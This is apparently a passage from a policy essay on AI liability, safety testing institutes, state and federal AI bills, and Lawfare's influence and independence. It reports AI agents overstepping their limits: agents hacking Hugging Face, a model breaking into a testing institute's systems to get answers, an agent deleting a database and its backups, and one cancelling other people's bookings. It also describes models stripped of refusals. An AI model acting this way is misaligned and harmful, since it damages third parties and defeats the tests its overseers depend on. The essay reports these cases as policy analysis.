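Van der Merwe and his co-authors had imagined a model creating a computer worm that escaped from a company's test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in a similar incident. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible, and says the company later disclosed breaches of several other services. Porcaro wants courts to apply strict liability to such systems.

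On 29 September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI in California. The group's position is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Such knowledge could be evidence of recklessness, which punitive damages usually require. But Hugging Face isn't the plaintiff, so the case may not directly test how negligence law treats an injured company.

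The hack looks like the kind of warning Weil had in mind. The known theft was minor, but the same behavior could have hit a more sensitive target. To set punitive damages, a jury would still have to decide how likely that was. Weil (2026) now calls for three changes to the law in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, published in Just Security, another national security law site.

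By contrast, Kate Klonick's Lawfare article *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) blames "self-serving hype" for steering regulators toward the wrong fixes, according to its summary. Her colleague Kevin Frazier had already opposed Weil outside Lawfare. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) describes Frazier as thinking that AI's norms were too new for courts to rely on existing tort law.

### Safety institutes and voluntary testing

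Several of the liability authors rely on people outside the AI companies to test models or write standards. Choi hoped that federal standards would help juries recognize carelessness, and van der Merwe and his co-authors wanted agencies to encourage good industry practice. AI safety institutes are the government bodies closest to that work, but none of these articles is mainly about them. Lawfare has also covered the wider shortage of public AI research, and one article cites an estimate that companies invest about $23,000 in AI for every dollar given to a federal program that gives researchers computing power.

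The Biden administration set up the American AI safety institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. The institute could test models and publish guidance but couldn't make a company hand over a model or delay a release. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models.

Both the American and British institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, with more emphasis on crime and national security. In June the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Robertson reported in *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute* that CAISI's new mission included ensuring American "dominance" of AI standards.

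CAISI kept testing models and on 5 May 2026 announced agreements with three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* describes the testing as voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI plan, according to the blog post *Washington just became AI's pre-deployment regulator* (2026), whose title overstates CAISI's power.

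Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that CAISI had only a marginal role in the 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and in that year's decision to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that CAISI has too little money and no basis in statute. Because no statute establishes CAISI, a later administration could close it or change its mission again without asking Congress.

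Britain's institute was also still testing models in 2026. In July it reported that during a test of hacking ability, one model had tried to break into the institute's own systems to find the answers.

Tort law could give developers a reason to accept voluntary testing. Courts treat a company's failure to follow industry safety customs as strong evidence of negligence. Now that five leading American developers have agreed to let CAISI test their models, a victim could argue that testing before release has become customary and that a developer who refused it was negligent. No court is known to have ruled on that argument. Liability could also discourage testing, because a developer who expects to be sued may not want a government tester to record its model's flaws.

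## AI bills and Lawfare's influence on the debate over AI risk

CAISI's testing is voluntary. Since 2024, legislators in California, New York and Washington have tried to turn some of the AI companies' safety promises into legal duties. Others in Washington have tried to stop the states from doing so. Lawfare covered both efforts closely, and much of the disagreement among its contributors was about which level of government should write the rules.

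### SB 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most advanced AI models to test them for catastrophic risks, and a developer who skipped the tests could have faced liability if something went wrong. The California legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Carnegie Endowment (2024) contrasted it with other state efforts on AI, which dealt with problems such as misinformation and discrimination.

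In Lawfare, Weil called the bill a major step forward for AI safety, with room for improvement. The bill fit his broader argument for liability. It would have put the duty to test in a statute, leaving judges less to decide about what a careful developer does.

On the other side, Ball and Rozenshtein argued in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (2024) that only the federal government should regulate AI models themselves. Rozenshtein later said that states could reasonably regulate data centers, which affect local electricity supplies, or the use of AI by landlords and employers. But he thought Congress existed to deal with questions like how a company builds its next model, which affects Minnesotans as much as Californians. The weakness of this position is that it depends on Congress, which still hasn't passed a law on frontier AI safety.

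### SB 53 and the interview with Scott Wiener

Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers and starts planning for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both bills. Three weeks after the signing, Frazier and colleagues interviewed him on *Scaling Laws*. Wiener said SB 1047 had been a liability law and "that didn't fly", so SB 53 was mainly a transparency law. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue had to disclose their full policies, and smaller companies had to disclose a summary.

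Rozenshtein asked whether a company could comply by announcing that it had no safety policy. Wiener confirmed that it could, but he expected few companies to try because of the public reaction. A subtler version of the problem has since arisen. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a Lawfare article by a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, reports that xAI complies by publishing a cursory document and that California has no realistic way to demand more.

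Rozenshtein also raised the First Amendment. Under a Supreme Court test known as *Zauderer*, the government can make companies disclose "factual and uncontroversial" information in a commercial setting. He suggested that SB 53 might pass this test because companies only have to report what they have already done. Wiener replied that if safety disclosures were unconstitutional, companies could also object to the filings that securities regulators require. However, a law that only requires companies to describe what they do is easier to defend in court but leaves them free to do very little.

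Frazier pressed Wiener on whether California was governing the whole country, since SB 53 would change how companies behaved everywhere. Wiener had objected when other states tried to apply their abortion laws to people outside their borders. He answered that imprisoning someone from another state for helping with an abortion was very different from setting rules for companies that do business in California. He agreed that a federal law would be better in principle, but said he was "not holding [his] breath". California had passed data privacy and net neutrality laws in 2018, and Congress had still passed neither.

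*Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025), published in Lawfare, argued more hopefully that SB 53 could be a blueprint for a coherent national framework. If other states copied it, companies would follow one set of rules in several states, which is much less burdensome than following a different set in each. New York soon gave that argument some support.

### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The act was not yet in force in early December 2026. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), which takes account of the amendments, gives a starting date of 1 January 2027, while the law firm Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives 1 July 2027.

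In 2025, while RAISE was before the legislature, Frazier and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argued against it in Lawfare. The version they criticized would have required a third party to inspect each company every year. They warned that if a handful of states passed similar laws, a company would need different auditors in different states, each measuring different things. RAISE was one of about 1,000 AI bills, and they thought such a patchwork could hold the country back in its competition with China.

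The final law is much closer to California's than they had feared. Like SB 53's main duties, it applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, describe the two laws as overwhelmingly similar. But according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, New York can fine a company $3 million for a repeat violation, compared with California's limit of $1 million, and its law, unlike California's, doesn't address whistleblowers.

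Bullock makes, in passing, what is probably the best case for RAISE published in Lawfare. New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules under the act, and could use them to require companies to do more than the bare minimum. He doubts the department can do this well, because it is a state financial agency trying to supervise software companies in California.

### Federal attempts at preemption

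No federal statute blocks state AI laws in general, despite repeated attempts to pass one. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, Republicans tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill. Bullock (2025) objected in Lawfare that dividing authority over AI between the states and the federal government was too complex to resolve "in a single stroke".

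President Trump then turned to executive action. His December 2025 order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already overrides some of them. The privacy group EPIC says neither the president nor the commission can override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado weakened its AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that xAI and the Justice Department had brought against it.

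To argue for preemption, Lawfare contributors mostly reused the arguments about national uniformity they had made against SB 1047 and RAISE. Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic state senator in Maryland, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry, replied during the fight over the moratorium. They argued that self-regulation had repeatedly failed and that Congress shouldn't restrict the states, which were the only governments ready to act.

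Bullock's 2026 article is more useful for judging particular bills, because he wants a federal law but opposes broad preemption. It covers the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed. The draft would have established CAISI in law and given it $100 million a year. CAISI would have licensed outside auditors and made rules about their conflicts of interest. Illinois also requires audits, but companies there choose and pay their auditors, and Bullock expects the auditors to compete by causing their customers as little trouble as possible.

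In return, the draft would have blocked, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Courts could apply that phrase only to laws expressly about development, or to any law that has the effect of regulating it. Bullock expected the second approach. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which only federal law could regulate.

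Under the draft's preemption clause, a court could block Idaho's law on child safety and chatbots. The law applies to companies that operate chatbots, but if the only practical way to comply is to train the model differently, a court could decide that Idaho is regulating development. Bullock concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply published on Substack, describes the clause as "extremely narrow".

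Obernolte and Trahan introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the earlier draft, with audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It expressly allows state protections for minors, which should make Idaho's law much less likely to be preempted.

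In November, Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so this version may matter most. It would give up much of the uniformity that Frazier and Thierer wanted, since a company could still face stricter audits in one state than another. Someone would also have to decide which laws count as more protective.

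### Different views of AI risk in 2026

These bills mostly cover what developers do before and after releasing a model. In *The AI Threat We’re Not Talking About*, Sam Hunter and Seamus Hughes (2026) argue that "abliterated" models, from which someone has removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests, are a more immediate threat than human extinction. Such a model will help a user make a bomb or recruit for an extremist group, and at least one business now sells the removal of safeguards as a service. The bills would do little to stop this, because if a developer has released a model for anyone to download, publishing a safety policy won't prevent a stranger from altering it.

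Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, are more concerned with systems that do what they are told. They describe an AI agent that ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups. Another agent, asked to book a gym class that was full, worked out how to cancel other people's reservations. Their third case is OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face. Each system completed its task in a way its controllers hadn't intended, like a genie granting a badly worded wish. This can happen without anyone removing a safeguard or meaning any harm.

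The journalist Robert Wright discussed both kinds of danger in June 2026, when Rozenshtein interviewed him about his book *The God Test* on Frazier and colleagues' podcast. Wright sees AI as a threshold in the history of life. He expects rapid progress to continue because neural networks can develop abilities from data without anyone designing those abilities. Networks trained to recognize images, for example, developed their own way of detecting edges, much as brains did through evolution. Wright worries most about competition among laboratories, companies and countries that are afraid of falling behind. He thinks a race with China toward superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, would be dangerously destabilizing, and he wants international governance.

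Rozenshtein already thought AI could plausibly matter more than the Industrial Revolution, so he asked what the cosmic framing added. The question is fair, because Wright's argument about competition doesn't depend on billions of years of history, and legislators could act on that argument without accepting the rest.

By September, attitudes in Washington had changed enough for *Lawfare Daily* to hold a panel on the "AI vibe shift". The panel included Frazier; Purser, who works on American policy at the AI auditing group AVERI; Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI; and Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. They discussed Trump's plans for an AI force and an AI czar, as well as a summit with China. Bullock traces the change to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. Officials who had dismissed such risks for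 months began to consider licensing models before release.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Lawfare's most prominent intervention in an AI dispute came earlier in the year, in the conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude model without restrictions, saying Claude wasn't ready for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Quartz (2026) reported that the government had never used the label against an American company, and that Congress had written the laws behind it to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries.

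Three days later, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) called the move "political theater" in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* and predicted it wouldn't last. Rozenshtein discussed it with Wittes the same day in a live conversation for *Lawfare Daily*. The Pentagon's formal letters to Anthropic are dated 3 March, a day after the article appeared. Anthropic filed two lawsuits the following Monday.

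University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by Rolling Stone and Reuters* (2026) records two interviews with journalists about the dispute. It is unclear whether any brief or ruling in the lawsuits cited the Lawfare article. Even if Anthropic's lawyers made the same arguments, that wouldn't show they got them from Lawfare, because Semafor's *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* reported that other legal scholars also expected the company to win.

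### Evidence of influence

Citations in court opinions, briefs and committee reports would be better evidence of Lawfare's influence than press interviews, but no such citation of its work on these bills is known. Nor is there a known count of how often scholars cite its AI articles. Frazier and Thierer cited Ball and Rozenshtein, but both articles appeared in Lawfare. Even a citation by a court does not prove influence. The Supreme Court cited a brief by Alan Butler, now EPIC's director, when it ruled that police need a warrant to search a cell phone, but the decision was unanimous, so it is hard to say that the brief changed anything.

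In February 2017, Trump tweeted a line from a Lawfare post criticizing a court's reasoning for blocking his travel ban. Wittes, who supported the ruling, complained that Trump had distorted the argument.

Officials pay attention to Lawfare, or at least find it a useful place to speak. Frazier, then a Tarbell fellow, interviewed Wiener on *Lawfare Daily* in August 2024, while SB 1047 was pending, and Wiener returned to discuss SB 53. Hester and Marcus wrote an article for the site, and one with nearly the same title, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, appears on the New York State Senate's website under Senator Kristen Gonzalez's name. This suggests that legislators shared the argument, but the moratorium lost by such a wide margin in the U.S. Senate that one article is unlikely to have decided the result.

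Wiener's account suggests that others influenced his AI bills more than Lawfare did. He said he became interested in AI safety through dinners with researchers and founders in San Francisco. He credited the open-source community with major changes to SB 1047, and a working group appointed by Newsom with the recommendations he added to SB 53. He did not mention Lawfare as an influence, and he had no obvious reason to leave it out while speaking on its podcast.

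Bullock's proposal is the Lawfare proposal that most closely matches a later bill. In his article on the Great American AI Act, he wrote that it would be reasonable to replace state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting with federal rules on the same subjects. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers exactly those three. Trahan's office had also shown some willingness to fix other problems he raised. But child safety groups and others had opposed the broad version of the preemption clause too, and narrowing a clause to match the rest of a bill is an obvious compromise. His article may have helped, but there is no direct evidence that the bill's drafters used it.

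Two other matches are weaker. Tran suggested SB 53 as a national model, and parts of the federal draft copied it almost word for word, but the drafters could have taken the wording directly from the California law. Ball later worked in the White House, according to Lawfare's list of podcast episodes, and the administration pursued the preemption he had recommended. By then, preemption was also popular among Republicans in Congress, and Thierer was urging it in his testimony for the hearing "AI at a Crossroads."

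Just Security also covers AI law and policy, and it shares some authors with Lawfare. Weil has written for both, and Arnold has an author page at Just Security (*Mackenzie Arnold*). Just Security has a topic page and archive for AI, while Lawfare files AI articles under cybersecurity and technology but has a podcast dedicated to AI. When an author makes a similar case on both sites, it is difficult to attribute the argument's influence to either one.

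### Independence

Lawfare's relationship with Bores raises the clearest question about its independence on AI bills. In July 2026, Frazier and colleagues interviewed him as a guest after he lost a Democratic primary for Congress. Lawfare disclosed in the episode notes that his campaign had focused on AI policy and that interest groups had spent money for and against him. By 29 September, Lawfare was calling him a co-host of *Scaling Laws*.

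Lawfare's September summary discloses that Bores is an assemblyman, and later notes by Frazier and colleagues add that he co-founded an organization called Who Decides. None of these summaries mentions that he sponsored the RAISE Act, and Lawfare isn't known to have explained how the show handles discussions of it. Unlike a guest such as Wiener, a co-host helps decide what to ask. One of Bores's episodes, recorded a week before the midterm elections, featured Stacey Abrams, a fellow Democrat. Frazier, who had argued against RAISE in Lawfare, gives the show some balance, but the show should tell listeners about Bores's part in the law whenever it comes up.

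Rozenshtein's case is different because he took his job at Anthropic after he criticized the Pentagon's treatment of the company in March 2026. Lawfare identified him at the time as its research director. LawAI's *Prof Alan Z. Rozenshtein* now lists him as a contributing editor at Lawfare, which suggests he no longer helps run it day to day. The later job doesn't show that he had a conflict of interest in March.

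Outside judgments of Lawfare's independence are older and aren't about AI. The journalist Glenn Greenwald accused it of a "courtier Beltway mentality" that served and justified people in power. In 2017, the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius called it "one of the most fair-minded chroniclers of national security issues". The article on Anthropic seems inconsistent with Greenwald's charge, since it attacked a decision by the defense secretary within days. But Greenwald was worried about closeness to the government, and companies also have power in AI policy, so Rozenshtein's move to Anthropic and Frazier's fellowship at the Abundance Institute are as relevant as Bores's seat in the legislature.
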